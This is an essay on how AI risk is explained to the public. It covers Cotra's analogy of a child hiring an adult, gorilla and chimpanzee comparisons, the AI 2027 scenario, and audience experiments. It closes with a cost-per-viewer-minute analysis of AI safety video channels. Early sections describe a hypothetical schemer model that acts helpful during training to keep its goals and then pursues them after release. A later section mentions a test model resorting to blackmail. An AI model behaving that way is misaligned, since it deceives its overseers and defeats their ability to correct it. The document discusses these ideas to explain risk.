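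- **Give each a trial period and compare results.** A sycophant will make the child happy for the length of the trial, and a schemer will behave well until it ends.

By the time the child is old enough to see the mistake, the money and the power may be gone.

Cotra spells out what stands for what, as the first two columns below show. The third gives some places where the match fails.

| In the story | In AI | Where they differ |
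|---|---|---|
| The child | People training a very capable model | People can practise on weaker models first |
| Hiring | Training, a search through many possible models for one that performs well | Applicants arrive with their motives, while training forms a model's motives |
| Interviews and trials | Judging a model by its outward behaviour | Researchers can look inside a model, though they understand little of what they find |
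| Adults who see through a child's tests | Models that can see through ours | An adult beats a child at nearly everything, while a model's abilities may be uneven |

The story implies that a test can't show which kind of applicant you have if all three kinds would behave well in it. Like the program that learned to spot cloudy days instead of tanks, a network that sees only red examples of Cotra's invented "thneeb" shape can score perfectly by learning the colour instead, and networks tend to do so.

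The story gives no evidence about how many of the applicants are schemers. If 99 in 100 were saints, a child who chose at random would probably be fine. Cotra treats this as an open dispute. Optimists expect training to produce something like a saint most easily, and pessimists expect it to produce a schemer most easily.

A reader could also come away from the story with several false ideas:

- **The AI is greedy.** Human schemers want money. Cotra's example of an AI schemer is a model trained to design drugs, which comes to care about physics and chemistry because understanding them helped it early in training. It works out that it is in training, acts helpful so that nobody changes its goals, and after its release pursues physics for its own sake.
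- **It was bad from the start.** Nobody let a crook in. The drug model's odd goal grew out of the training itself.
- **Every model has a hidden agenda.** Some optimists call the whole analogy too anthropomorphic, because a model might act from habit or as a tool, with no long-term goals at all.
- **There is only one hire.** A company could train many models and reward them for reporting one another. Pessimists doubt that this would work, since schemers might do better by cooperating, but a reader of the story may not think of it.

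### Gorillas and cats

Another common analogy compares humans with a less intelligent species. The AI researcher Stuart Russell calls it "the gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible*. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans. Gorillas are stronger than we are, but their survival now depends on what we decide. The analogy puts humans in the gorillas' place and treats AI research as the accident. If intelligence gave humans control over gorillas, we could lose control by building something more intelligent than ourselves.

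*AGI Analogies* (2018) uses an analogy with cats. Two cats agree not to run across a room, whatever happens. A person with a laser pointer easily makes them break the agreement, and the cats don't recognise this as an attack. This analogy supports an inference that the gorilla analogy doesn't. If the less intelligent side can't recognise the method of attack, our failure to imagine how a machine might defeat us is poor evidence that it couldn't.

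The gorilla comparison doesn't fit the way machines come about, since gorillas never designed, tested or switched off humans. Human power over gorillas also came from the species as a whole, through inventions such as the gun, and one unarmed person alone in a gorilla's forest would not be in charge.

The gorilla comparison can give readers different false ideas from those in Cotra's story. Evolution gave both humans and gorillas a drive to survive and breed, so a reader may assume that machines will have it too. The comparison leaves out the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on such a drive. Other readers will imagine that machines must hate us before they can harm us, although people harm gorillas mostly by clearing forest for their own purposes. Hopeful readers may recall that people also set up gorilla reserves and conclude that machines would do the same for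 us.

### Barnett's objection

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) accepts that a comparison can explain a concept. He objects that people pass comparisons off as arguments, and that this gives listeners the impression of a specific, credible model of AI that nobody has. His examples come from well-known writers and researchers, who have likened AI to a superior alien species, an octopus known only from its sea-snail ancestors, an actress playing a part, an engineered virus, and whatever a magician might summon. Together, these comparisons convey that AI is alarming but explain very little about how it works.

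Barnett thinks people choose comparisons for the picture they evoke. In an interview, Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, animals that may be charming when young but could tear your face off as adults. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. Chimpanzees show that a careful upbringing doesn't guarantee a safe adult, which suggests that a trained AI could be dangerous but not that it is likely to be. A listener who pictures the chimpanzee may not notice the difference.

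One critic replied that golden retrievers are the more selective example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Barnett answered that nobody has bred chimpanzees for good temper, whereas AI training does select for good behaviour. Both have a point, because the success rate of domestication is tiny among all species but much higher among those that people have seriously tried to tame. Barnett says that anyone who uses a comparison as evidence should collect all the relevant cases before drawing a conclusion. This is hard because people disagree about which cases are relevant, as they did about dogs.

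He has a similar objection to comparisons with evolution. Explainers often point out that evolution selected our ancestors for having many surviving children, yet people today care about friends and careers even when these do nothing for reproduction. A trained AI might likewise end up with goals its makers never intended. Barnett cites the researcher Quintin Pope, who argues that modern people grow up in the modern world and learn from it throughout their lives, so they are closer to a new training run than to an old model in a new setting. A defender could reply that our genes, the most fixed thing about us, did come from the old environment.

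The most common reply to Barnett was that beginners need analogies. No superintelligence exists, so any description of one has to draw on things that do. Even saying that AI runs on computer chips will remind people of their laptops. Barnett had said he expected AIs to be "born directly into our society" and shaped to fill human roles. A critic called this an unacknowledged analogy with children. Barnett replied that he had meant it as a picture, not an argument, and added a sentence to make that clear. The critic then asked him for a case for AI risk that was short, vivid enough for the public and free of analogies. Barnett didn't offer one, and said he shouldn't need a full model of the problem to make a narrow point about analogies.

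A defender of analogies might say that you can use chimps to explain AI without having a theory of AI, and this seems right for a first explanation. Barnett's objection is strongest when the explainer goes from describing what could happen to saying how likely it is. One commenter suggested giving two rival comparisons and saying where AI falls between them. An explainer who offers both the chimpanzee and the golden retriever has to say what makes AI more like one than the other, which is the direct argument Barnett wanted.

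### The comparisons people already make

Beginners also have their own analogies. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They recruited 12,933 people in twelve monthly rounds between May 2023 and August 2024, and collected 11,790 valid answers from a nationally representative sample. Using software that groups similar sentences, they identified 20 common metaphors.

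The most popular answers were a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent), a search engine (9 per cent), an assistant (8 per cent) and a robot (8 per cent). A thief was the rarest, given 57 times. Two per cent chose an animal, and they split much as Cotra and Barnett did. Some described a dog learning tricks, and another described a tame wolf that "has potential to be dangerous".

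These starting points affect which step of the argument people miss. Someone who thinks of AI as a calculator will wonder how it could have goals, while someone who thinks of the Terminator accepts that it has goals but probably imagines the wrong ones. Four per cent described AI as a child, eager to learn from the adults around it. In Cotra's story the humans are the child, so these readers have to reverse the roles before they can follow it.

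Human-like descriptions of AI rose by 34 per cent over the period and warmth by 41 per cent, according to a software-based measure, while competence fell by 8 per cent. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. Cheng and colleagues found that people's metaphors helped predict how far they trusted AI. Demographic details and use of AI explained 12 per cent of the differences in trust, and adding the metaphors and their tone raised this to 21 per cent. This doesn't show that a new metaphor would change anyone's trust, since people who already trust AI may choose friendlier comparisons. The survey also ended in August 2024, before most people had seen an AI carry out a long task by itself.

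Specialists don't all see AI the same way either. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals, conducted in 2021 and 2023, and on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. Views of AI systems ranged from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind", and the professionals had trouble communicating about AI across groups such as colleagues, friends and family. Anthis and colleagues warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on a familiar frame.

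### What a short version leaves out

Explainers often shorten a good analogy and lose the part that made it convincing. Holden Karnofsky, who first published Cotra's essay on his blog, retells her story in a few sentences in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He keeps the fortune, the missing references and the three kinds of applicant, and asks how an eight-year-old could tell the applicants apart, but he leaves out the child's failed tests. A reader who thinks "I'd just give them a trial run" has to go back to the original to learn why that wouldn't work. The podcast episode *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also opens with a short version, but immediately compares the child's position to humanity's in training very capable models.

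A LessWrong writer made the general argument after reading several summaries of AI risk intended for the public. Short words don't make a text simple if each sentence still contains several new ideas. The writer expected most people to react to one such summary with "I understand all those words individually, but not together". The proposed replacement was longer, and went one step at a time:

1. People have mostly built technology by understanding how it works.
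2. With machine learning, nobody tells the computer how to produce the results, and often nobody knows how it does so.
3. It may therefore behave in ways that nobody expected or wanted.
4. If the system is powerful, the results could be catastrophic.

A shortened explanation can also keep the wrong details. A poster for PauseAI explained that a narrow AI learns chess by playing it, while a general AI invents a chess AI to use as a tool. The writer's partner thought this meant that a general AI is an AI that makes chess AIs.

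The writer's third example was a very compressed version of the species comparison, in which an orangutan uses a stick to control juice while humans control the orangutan. It ended by asking whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The writer rewrote it with chimpanzees, explained that humans can destroy their habitats or put them in zoos, and asked whether chimpanzees are better off because we exist. The rewrite is much clearer, but one commenter preferred the original's odd question because it makes readers think about their own position as inventors. Someone else thought that question was silly because orangutans did not invent humans.

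The writer hadn't tested any of this on a wider audience. A drama teacher who read the examples, including the improved ones, guessed that ten of the hundred or so people the teacher regularly dealt with would understand them if they spent twenty seconds on them.

### A story with dates

A scenario is much longer than an analogy, but readers don't have to translate it into claims about AI. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2025 AI assistants attempt tasks such as ordering burritos and often bungle them. By early 2026 OpenBrain is making progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster with its AI's help, and by January 2027 the next model can triple the company's pace. Over the rest of that year AI overtakes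 people at everything. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it all away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved, and on comments from more than 100 people. They call the task "impossible" and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go.

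Dates and named characters make it harder for a writer to skip steps. An essayist can write that AI would speed up research and then escape human control, but a scenario writer has to decide what the Chinese government does in the middle of 2026, who steals OpenBrain's model, and what the safety team notices. Readers can then say which of these events they find implausible. Dates also let people check the story afterwards, as Mowshowitz did with the pace of AI research. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, held up well. It got many things wrong, but it predicted export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs over a year before ChatGPT came out.

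Readers can easily read more into the dates than the writers intended. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for human-level general AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the event a 5 per cent chance in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and smaller chances in later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there's a 75 per cent chance that the event comes later, and the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50 per cent.

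Scott Alexander had already explained some of what the scenario's title leaves out in *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the project, and they kept the 2027 date partly because "it would be annoying to change". Others on the team expected it later. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning the team thought there was about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast.

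The details cause a similar problem. They make the story easier to believe, but each one adds doubt, as each step in the argument does. If twenty independent events each have a 90 per cent chance of happening, the chance that they all happen is only about 12 per cent.

Even the numbers need care. "50 per cent faster" means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The team attributes only about half of AI progress to algorithms, and most of the rest to more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, total progress is only 25 per cent faster:

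(½ × 1.5) + (½ × 1) = 1.25.

The team explains its terms and uncertainty carefully, but much of the explanation is in footnotes and boxes, which readers who want to know what happens next will probably skip.

Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it more entertaining, which may have changed what people remember. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* complains that the thriller about an arms race with China overwhelms the part about AI safety, which only readers who already care about safety will think is the most important. A politician could reasonably finish the story wanting to beat China. The writers say that they aren't recommending anything and that their goal is accuracy, but this doesn't stop readers from looking for a moral. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading it both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction meant to persuade readers of its writers'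 beliefs.

More scenarios would help, because readers who have seen several are less likely to assume that any one of them will happen. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that his team hoped to inspire many others to write them, and the team planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. The think tank CFG has written a set of scenarios for policymakers. *AI 2027* also became a video, so some people know the story without having seen the footnotes.

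### One victim or many

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis to test whether stories work better than statistics. Her team wrote stories about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. The team asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to read one story, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

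Every story raised concern, and stories about individual victims raised it more. The difference was very small, at 0.06 on the concern measure, though a difference this size would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.016).

Ward's team then used a mediation analysis to find out why. This splits the effect of the victim into a part that runs through some other factor and a part left over. They looked at how vivid people found the story and how controllable the risk seemed to them:

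−0.06 (total) = −0.04 (through vividness and control) − 0.02 (left over).

The minus signs mean that statistics produced less concern than individual victims. Almost all of the −0.04 came through vividness, and control contributed almost nothing (0.002). The team concluded that vividness fully explained the effect, because the remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.422). That's a little too strong, since it is still a third of the total. The team also chose at random who read about an individual, but couldn't do the same for how vivid people found the story. A story that worries someone for another reason may also seem more vivid to them.

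The team advises anyone who wants to raise concern to use vivid examples. They think readers will struggle to see the danger in asking an AI to copy a strawberry exactly, down to its cells. They prefer to describe AIs that do human work, earn money and rent more hardware until there are billions of them. A commenter objected that people use the strawberry example deep into a conversation, to illustrate a technical difficulty and not to frighten anyone, and one of the team accepted this. The commenter was happy with vivid examples as long as they were accurate, but thought that concern was "not a good target" unless people also understood something true. The experiment hadn't tested either example, and the one about billions of AIs has no individual victim.

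A story that raises concern may still leave people's decisions unchanged. In a study of climate change, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents a factual report, an AI-written letter from an imaginary person in the future, or an AI-written letter that seemed to come from their own future child. Both letters made parents feel more concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to an environmental charity. A story about a stranger poisoned by a nerve agent, which is less personal than a letter from one's own child, may also fail to change decisions, though people may respond differently to AI than to climate change.

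### Real incidents and human-sounding words

A real incident has an advantage over an invented one because nobody can say it couldn't happen, but it isn't always more moving. In Ward's experiment, the most compelling story was about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, the only story her team hadn't based on news reports. That may be because a nerve agent is more frightening than a biased camera.

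As with an analogy, people have to get from a real incident to the conclusion. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting offensive messages within a day of its release in 2016. This shows that a company can lose control of what its product says, but not that the product had a goal. More recently, Anthropic's Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. That sounds much closer to scheming, but the executive was fictional, and researchers had built the simulation to see what models would do under pressure. The story is more compelling without these details, but leaving them out makes it false.

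Both incidents appear in an experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects how people react. The researchers recruited American adults with no background in computer science. They took neutral articles about language models and recommendation systems and made two versions of each. One version says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other says that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

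A separate "Doomsday" group read three articles about the dangers of AI, including the stories about Tay and the blackmail. Everyone answered questions before and after reading. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 of the 900 people, 97 of them in the Doomsday group.

The researchers report their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the data are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there isn't.

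| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Human-like against neutral wording, both technologies together | Evidence for little or no effect on 12 of 13 measures; the other was inconclusive |
| Doomsday articles: AI's effect on society | Opinions became more negative (Bayes factor 147,324) |
| Doomsday articles: safety testing | Confidence fell (36.87) |
| Doomsday articles: AI replacing human work | Evidence for little or no change (7.01) |
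| Doomsday articles: humans losing control of AI | Inconclusive |

Human-like wording therefore made little difference in a single sitting, at least to these questions. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could still build up over years of reading. They also changed only the verbs and who was doing what, so their result doesn't answer Barnett, who objects to whole analogies, such as a chimpanzee or an alien. A larger comparison might have more effect than a few words. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people favoured rehabilitation more after reading about crime as a "virus" than as a "beast".

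The Doomsday articles clearly changed some opinions. The huge figure for society measures how strong the evidence of a change is, not how much opinions changed, and nobody checked how long the change lasted. The figure for safety testing is less reliable because the researchers used different questions before and after, and everyone saw them in the same order, so some of the drop could come from the questions.

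The inconclusive result matters most for anyone explaining the intelligence explosion. These 97 people read about AIs that drift from their goals, seek power and resort to blackmail, and passed a test on the material. They left with a lower opinion of AI, but the experiment couldn't show whether they had become more likely to think that humans might be unable to turn AI off.

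## Explanatory videos: production, reach and cost

People watching a video seldom go back over a step that didn't make sense, as readers of an FAQ or a long scenario can, so the video's makers have to choose one pace for everyone. But they can reach people who would never have opened the text, because YouTube and TikTok show videos to people who weren't looking for them.

### From one episode to full-time channels

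*Extra Credits*, a web series about video games, released an episode on the singularity in the early 2010s. It gave a non-technical introduction to the intelligence explosion and directed viewers to the Singularity Institute at the end. An admirer shared it on LessWrong and asked readers to watch it to encourage the makers. Somebody asked whether the episode had affected the institute's web traffic, but nobody in the thread had a figure. One commenter offered the nearest thing to a measurement, recalling that the show's fans had once quickly given tens of thousands of dollars after its artist injured a shoulder.

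Robert Miles, who also started AISafety.info, has been making videos about AI safety for about ten years, on his own channel and as a guest on Computerphile, a channel about computer science. Rational Animations, a larger team, makes animated explainers and short stories. Drew Spartz runs AI Species, now usually called Species, which has more than 300,000 subscribers. In July 2025, Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd announced a channel from 80,000 Hours, hosted by Floyd, in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*. *What's going on in video in AI safety these days?* lists several more channels, including three run by John Leaver.

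A video's reach can depend on its title rather than on how well it explains its subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a video Spartz made about the experiment in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail. The video flopped at first, so he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. With the same explanation, the video then got 10 million views.

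Organisations can also pay to reach someone else's audience. ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views across all its videos in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million.

### One video from script to launch

AI in Context released its first long video, *We're not ready for superintelligence*, on 9 July 2025. In it, Floyd takes viewers through the *AI 2027* scenario. His team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The video had 8.9 million by December 2025 and passed 10 million in 2026.

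The team spent very little time looking for an idea, because the story came from the scenario. They spent three to four weeks on the outline and script, three days filming with a professional crew in a rented studio, and about four and a half weeks editing. A typical round of editing brought more than 200 comments, from complaints that a cut felt too fast to suggestions to reshoot a whole section. Writing took the most effort and still overran, so they had to reshoot some parts and record extra narration.

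They had planned a plainer video, like the explainers from the news site Vox. But Phoebe Brooks, who produced and edited it, came from film, and Floyd used to act, so it turned out more like cinema. They filmed parts of the story as a board game. Someone who works on another big channel thought the opening was "genius" and showed it to a colleague.

The video's visuals probably did more to attract people than to explain anything. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*, it played the video's audio to podcast listeners as a summary of his forecast and told them it was clear without the pictures.

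On launch day, 80,000 Hours announced the video to its 500,000 newsletter subscribers. The share of people who clicked on the video when they saw it then rose over time, which suggests that the people reached through YouTube were more interested than the newsletter's readers. The team also kept changing the title and the thumbnail, the small picture that people click on. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes testing several thumbnails at once for about six hours, because the results at three hours often change later. The team usually changes titles and thumbnails at different times so that it can tell which change made the difference. It once used paid adverts to test thumbnails before a launch, but the results didn't match what happened afterwards.

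The channel's second long video was *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, about the chatbot Grok, which had started to post abuse and call itself "MechaHitler". The team's figures for the two videos, from December 2025, show how much results can vary when the same people do similar work:

| | *AI 2027* video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make | About 9 weeks | About 11 weeks |
| Direct costs | $50,000 | $64,000 |
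| Total, with staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | About $0.40 |

The Grok video retained viewers better than the first video but reached fewer than a third as many. The team guesses that it reached fewer because people shared it less, its story trailed off in the second half, and a new channel's second video is less of a novelty. Links from outside YouTube brought 4 per cent of the first video's traffic and 1.1 per cent of the second's. Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube, told his subscribers to watch the Grok video twice, but this had no obvious effect on its views.

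The average view covered 29 per cent of the video, or about nine and a half minutes. The team asked the AI model Claude for a benchmark, and it suggested 40 to 50 per cent as a solid result for a long video. Messinger thought this was far too high, and a commenter pointed out that people naturally watch a smaller share of a longer video. The average does not show how many views reached the ending. The number could be anywhere from zero, if everyone left after nine and a half minutes, to about 2.6 million, if 29 per cent watched everything and the rest left at once.

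This matters because the request to viewers comes at the end, when Floyd explains what people can do and directs them to links below the video, including 80,000 Hours, the course provider BlueDot and ControlAI. The team wants viewers to act, but says it isn't sure what to ask them to do. It also has no good data on who is watching or whether they change what they do. It guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, so the equivalent of an hour's reading would cost between 33 cents and $33. The team says even the worst case compares well with other projects that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile.

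One viewer who had read *AI 2027* wrote that the video was more moving than the text. Others thought the video left out too much. One critic wanted Floyd to make clear that the forecast relies heavily on its writers' judgement, since viewers who don't share their intuitions have little reason to accept their dates. Another complained that the video didn't make an argument. The team similarly felt that its first two videos hadn't addressed its central message directly, so it made a third to go through the whole argument.

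### Long videos, clips and short films

Michaël Trazzi previously made long interviews and a documentary, but in 2025 he began posting a clip a day on TikTok, mostly taken from other people's interviews. His most popular clip had 1.4 million views. About 217,000 people (15.5 per cent) watched it to the end, and 11,000 began to follow him. Critics doubted that people scrolling idly take much in. Trazzi replied that most of his viewing time came from clips of one to four minutes, which are long enough to make a complete point, and that new followers would see more on the subject later. Another defender of clips argued that watching one also leads the platform to show the viewer similar videos.

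Spartz suggested looking at what advertisers pay, since they care about influencing an audience. YouTube's adverts bring in roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views of a long video, and he estimated that a view of a short one is worth between a tenth and a hundredth as much. Length matters less among long videos. His 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute one about $4. But advertisers want to sell things, and a video might lead someone to buy a product even if they didn't follow its argument.

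Suzy Shepherd wrote and directed *Writing Doom*, a short film that makes the argument through fiction. In it, a group of television writers try to work out a plot about superintelligence. The film won the $20,000 grand prize in a contest run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) argues that an original work like this adds more than another video about *AI 2027*. He thinks many viewers subscribe to all the channels, so five videos on the same scenario may reach largely the same people.

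### Counting viewer-minutes

To compare such different videos, donors need a common unit. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person. They adjust it for quality and divide by cost:

score = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost.

| Factor | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
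|---|---|---|
| Views and length | How many times people started the video, and how long it lasts | The platform |
| Share watched | The average fraction of the video that people watch | The creator's data, or an assumed 33 per cent |
| Qa, audience quality | The value of reaching the average viewer, where a random person anywhere in the world counts as 1 | Judgement, usually from 0.1 to 100 |
| Qf, fidelity | How well the video conveys its message and how important that message is, with the average Robert Miles video as 1 | Judgement, usually from 0.01 to 10 |
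| Qm, alignment of message | How close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to spread | Judgement, from −1 to 1 |
| Cost | Money spent plus the value of unpaid work, minus income from adverts and sponsors | Partly records, partly estimates |

They considered using income to set audience quality. Average income is about $12,000 worldwide and $86,000 in the United States, so an American viewer would count about 7 times as much as the average viewer worldwide. But they would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami, and weighting by income would favor the developer.

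To score fidelity, the evaluator estimates how many minutes of a video are worth one minute of Miles's videos. If it takes five, Qf is 1/5. This is the only factor that comes close to measuring comprehension, but the evaluator sets it by watching the video, not by asking viewers what they understood. It also combines clarity with importance, so a clear video about a minor point and a muddled one about a major point could get the same score.

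The alignment score depends explicitly on the evaluator's goals, so two people can apply the formula correctly and score the same video differently. An evaluator who most wants viewers to change careers, and cares half as much about persuading them to support a pause in AI development, would give a video calling for a pause 0.5. A campaigner with the opposite priorities would give it 1.

### A worked example

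A commenter tried the method on *Writing Doom*, which then had 507,000 views and runs for 27 minutes. Assuming that the average viewer watched a third of it,

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes.

Dividing that total by the $20,000 prize gives 228 viewer-minutes per dollar, before any adjustment for quality. The prize stands in for the cost because the commenter didn't know whether it had covered Shepherd's expenses and time. Trazzi believed she had spent less than $20,000, and perhaps less than $10,000, not counting the value of her time.

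Small changes to the inputs move the result a long way:

| Assumption | Result per dollar |
|---|---|
| The commenter's figures | 228 |
| Viewers watch 12 per cent | 82 |
| Viewers watch half | 342 |
| The film cost $10,000 | 456 |
| Qa = 4, Qf = 0.5, Qm = 1 | 456 |
| Qa = 12, Qf = 1, Qm = 1 | 2,738 |
| Qa = 2, Qf = 0.1, Qm = 1 | 46 |
| Qa = 1, Qf = 1, Qm = −0.5 | −114 |

The fourth and fifth rows have the same final score by coincidence, and the score alone doesn't show whether a film was cheaper or had a better audience. The sixth row uses the weights Abramovitch gave Miles, and its result is 60 times the one below it. Even within the ranges Abramovitch calls normal, audience quality and fidelity together can change a score by a factor of a million. The platform's view counts are accurate by comparison, so the ranking depends largely on how those two factors are judged.

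### What the channels cost

Abramovitch collected costs from grant records and the creators. The last column below comes from Michael Dickens, a commenter who reworked the spreadsheet to count views instead of minutes, without weighting for quality.

| Channel | Cost counted | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | $24,000 | 217 |
| AI in Context | $126,000 for its first long video | 36 |
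| AI Species | $200,000, half of it for Spartz's time | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution, a podcast | $750,000, minus $500,000 of income | 23 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million, at $100,000 a year | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 |

In Abramovitch's own ranking of cost-effectiveness, AI Species and Cognitive Revolution did best, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Rational Animations had the most views but came eighth, with or without the weights for quality. Abramovitch attributes this to its spending more than all the others combined. Relative to cost, Trazzi's clips did badly on minutes watched but came first by a wide margin on views.

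The right ranking depends on how much later minutes of viewing are worth compared with the first. One critic would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, even though the hour-long video would total more minutes (240 million against 200 million). Dickens also thought that the first minute matters far more than the hundredth. Abramovitch agreed that later minutes are worth somewhat less, but not enough to abandon the measure. He would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes, and asked when anybody had last acted because of a video of a minute or less. Still, the critic is right that short videos rank low largely because of the unit chosen.

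Good channels scored between 150 and 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. For comparison, Abramovitch estimated that a dollar would buy 10 viewer-minutes if spent paying people the average world wage to watch, about 8 if spent on YouTube promotion, and about 8 if spent on a Super Bowl advert, or 24 after adjusting for its richer audience. The advertising figures exclude production costs.

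AI in Context's later figures put its first video higher, at about 525 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weights (1.4 million hours of viewing for $160,000). The cost is higher than in Abramovitch's table mainly because the team valued its staff's time more highly. People have also kept watching the video since 80,000 Hours paid for it, so this figure rises over time.

Subtracting income from costs creates another problem, as Abramovitch admits. Cognitive Revolution's net cost is $250,000. If its sponsors had paid another $249,000, its net cost would have been $1,000 and its score 250 times as high, with the same audience. A podcast that breaks even has no meaningful score, because its net cost is zero.

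### The argument over the inputs

Trazzi's clips scored only 18. The day after the ranking came out, he replied that Abramovitch had underestimated his viewing time about tenfold and overestimated his costs. He put the cost at $8,000, for four weeks of his work at $2,000 a week. With his corrections, the score rose to 389.

Abramovitch didn't accept the cost. Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, so at $2,000 a week the cost should be $26,000. Otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while, although they would want a salary eventually. Trazzi gave way on this but not on the minutes:

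| Version | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | About 430,000 | $24,000 | 18 |
| Trazzi's first correction | About 3.1 million | $8,000 | 389 |
| His minutes, Abramovitch's cost | 4.15 million | $26,000 | 160 |

Trazzi called 18 and 389 "quality-adjusted", but the arithmetic works only if they are plain viewer-minutes. Abramovitch gave the clips an overall quality weight of 0.1, which lowers their score from 160 to 16. Trazzi estimated the weight at 1, after halving his first fidelity figure to match the scale used for other channels, and that leaves the score at 160. Correcting the data therefore didn't settle whether clips are cost-effective.

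Trazzi's correction of the minutes is convincing, because the original figures of 18 viewer-minutes and 217 views per dollar imply that people watched for about five seconds per view. Abramovitch replied that he had asked for viewing time but received only view counts, so he had to estimate the time. Trazzi said that total viewing time is hard to extract from TikTok, that he had been away from his computer, and that nobody had told him it was the most important number.

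The standard assumption that viewers watch 33 per cent of a video may be too high for podcasts. Viewers watched an average of 12 per cent of Trazzi's most popular ones, so the assumption would overstate their viewing time almost threefold. Trazzi also found that the 17 million views listed for FLI's podcast were for FLI's whole channel. About 12 million came from three films about killer drones and nuclear war, and the podcast itself had about a million. Abramovitch agreed that this entry was very uncertain. He had begun to work out how the share watched varies with length, but stopped when creators started to send him their real figures. For AI Species, he had assumed 50 per cent until Spartz told him that 30 to 35 per cent was more realistic and sent the data.

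They also disagreed about paid promotion. Some podcasts buy adverts that add to their view counts, and Trazzi objected that their scores then mostly reflect the price of adverts. Abramovitch answered that the costs already include the adverts, and that paying to distribute a video is as legitimate as paying to make one. Another commenter doubted that people who hadn't chosen a video would watch it as closely as those who had. Chen agreed, but thought it was still unclear how much to discount such views.

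Miles found a bigger discrepancy than Trazzi had. He had received about $300,000 in grants, not $1 million, and the estimate seemed to leave out his work for Computerphile, which he put at 97 million viewer-minutes. He concluded that the ranking had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. If you accept that figure, correcting the viewer-minutes still raises his cost-effectiveness by a factor of about four.

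The weights were disputed as much as the data. Abramovitch had asked about fifty people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Abramovitch gave Miles an audience weight of 12 and Rational Animations a weight of 4. But he had met 46 of the fifty at Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, and at a regular social evening, and he accepts that this favours one local community. Trazzi thought people named Miles because he was the first AI safety YouTuber. Trazzi also pointed out that Abramovitch rated the quality of Trazzi's own YouTube channel at a sixtieth of Miles's, although the channel's second most popular video is an interview with Miles.

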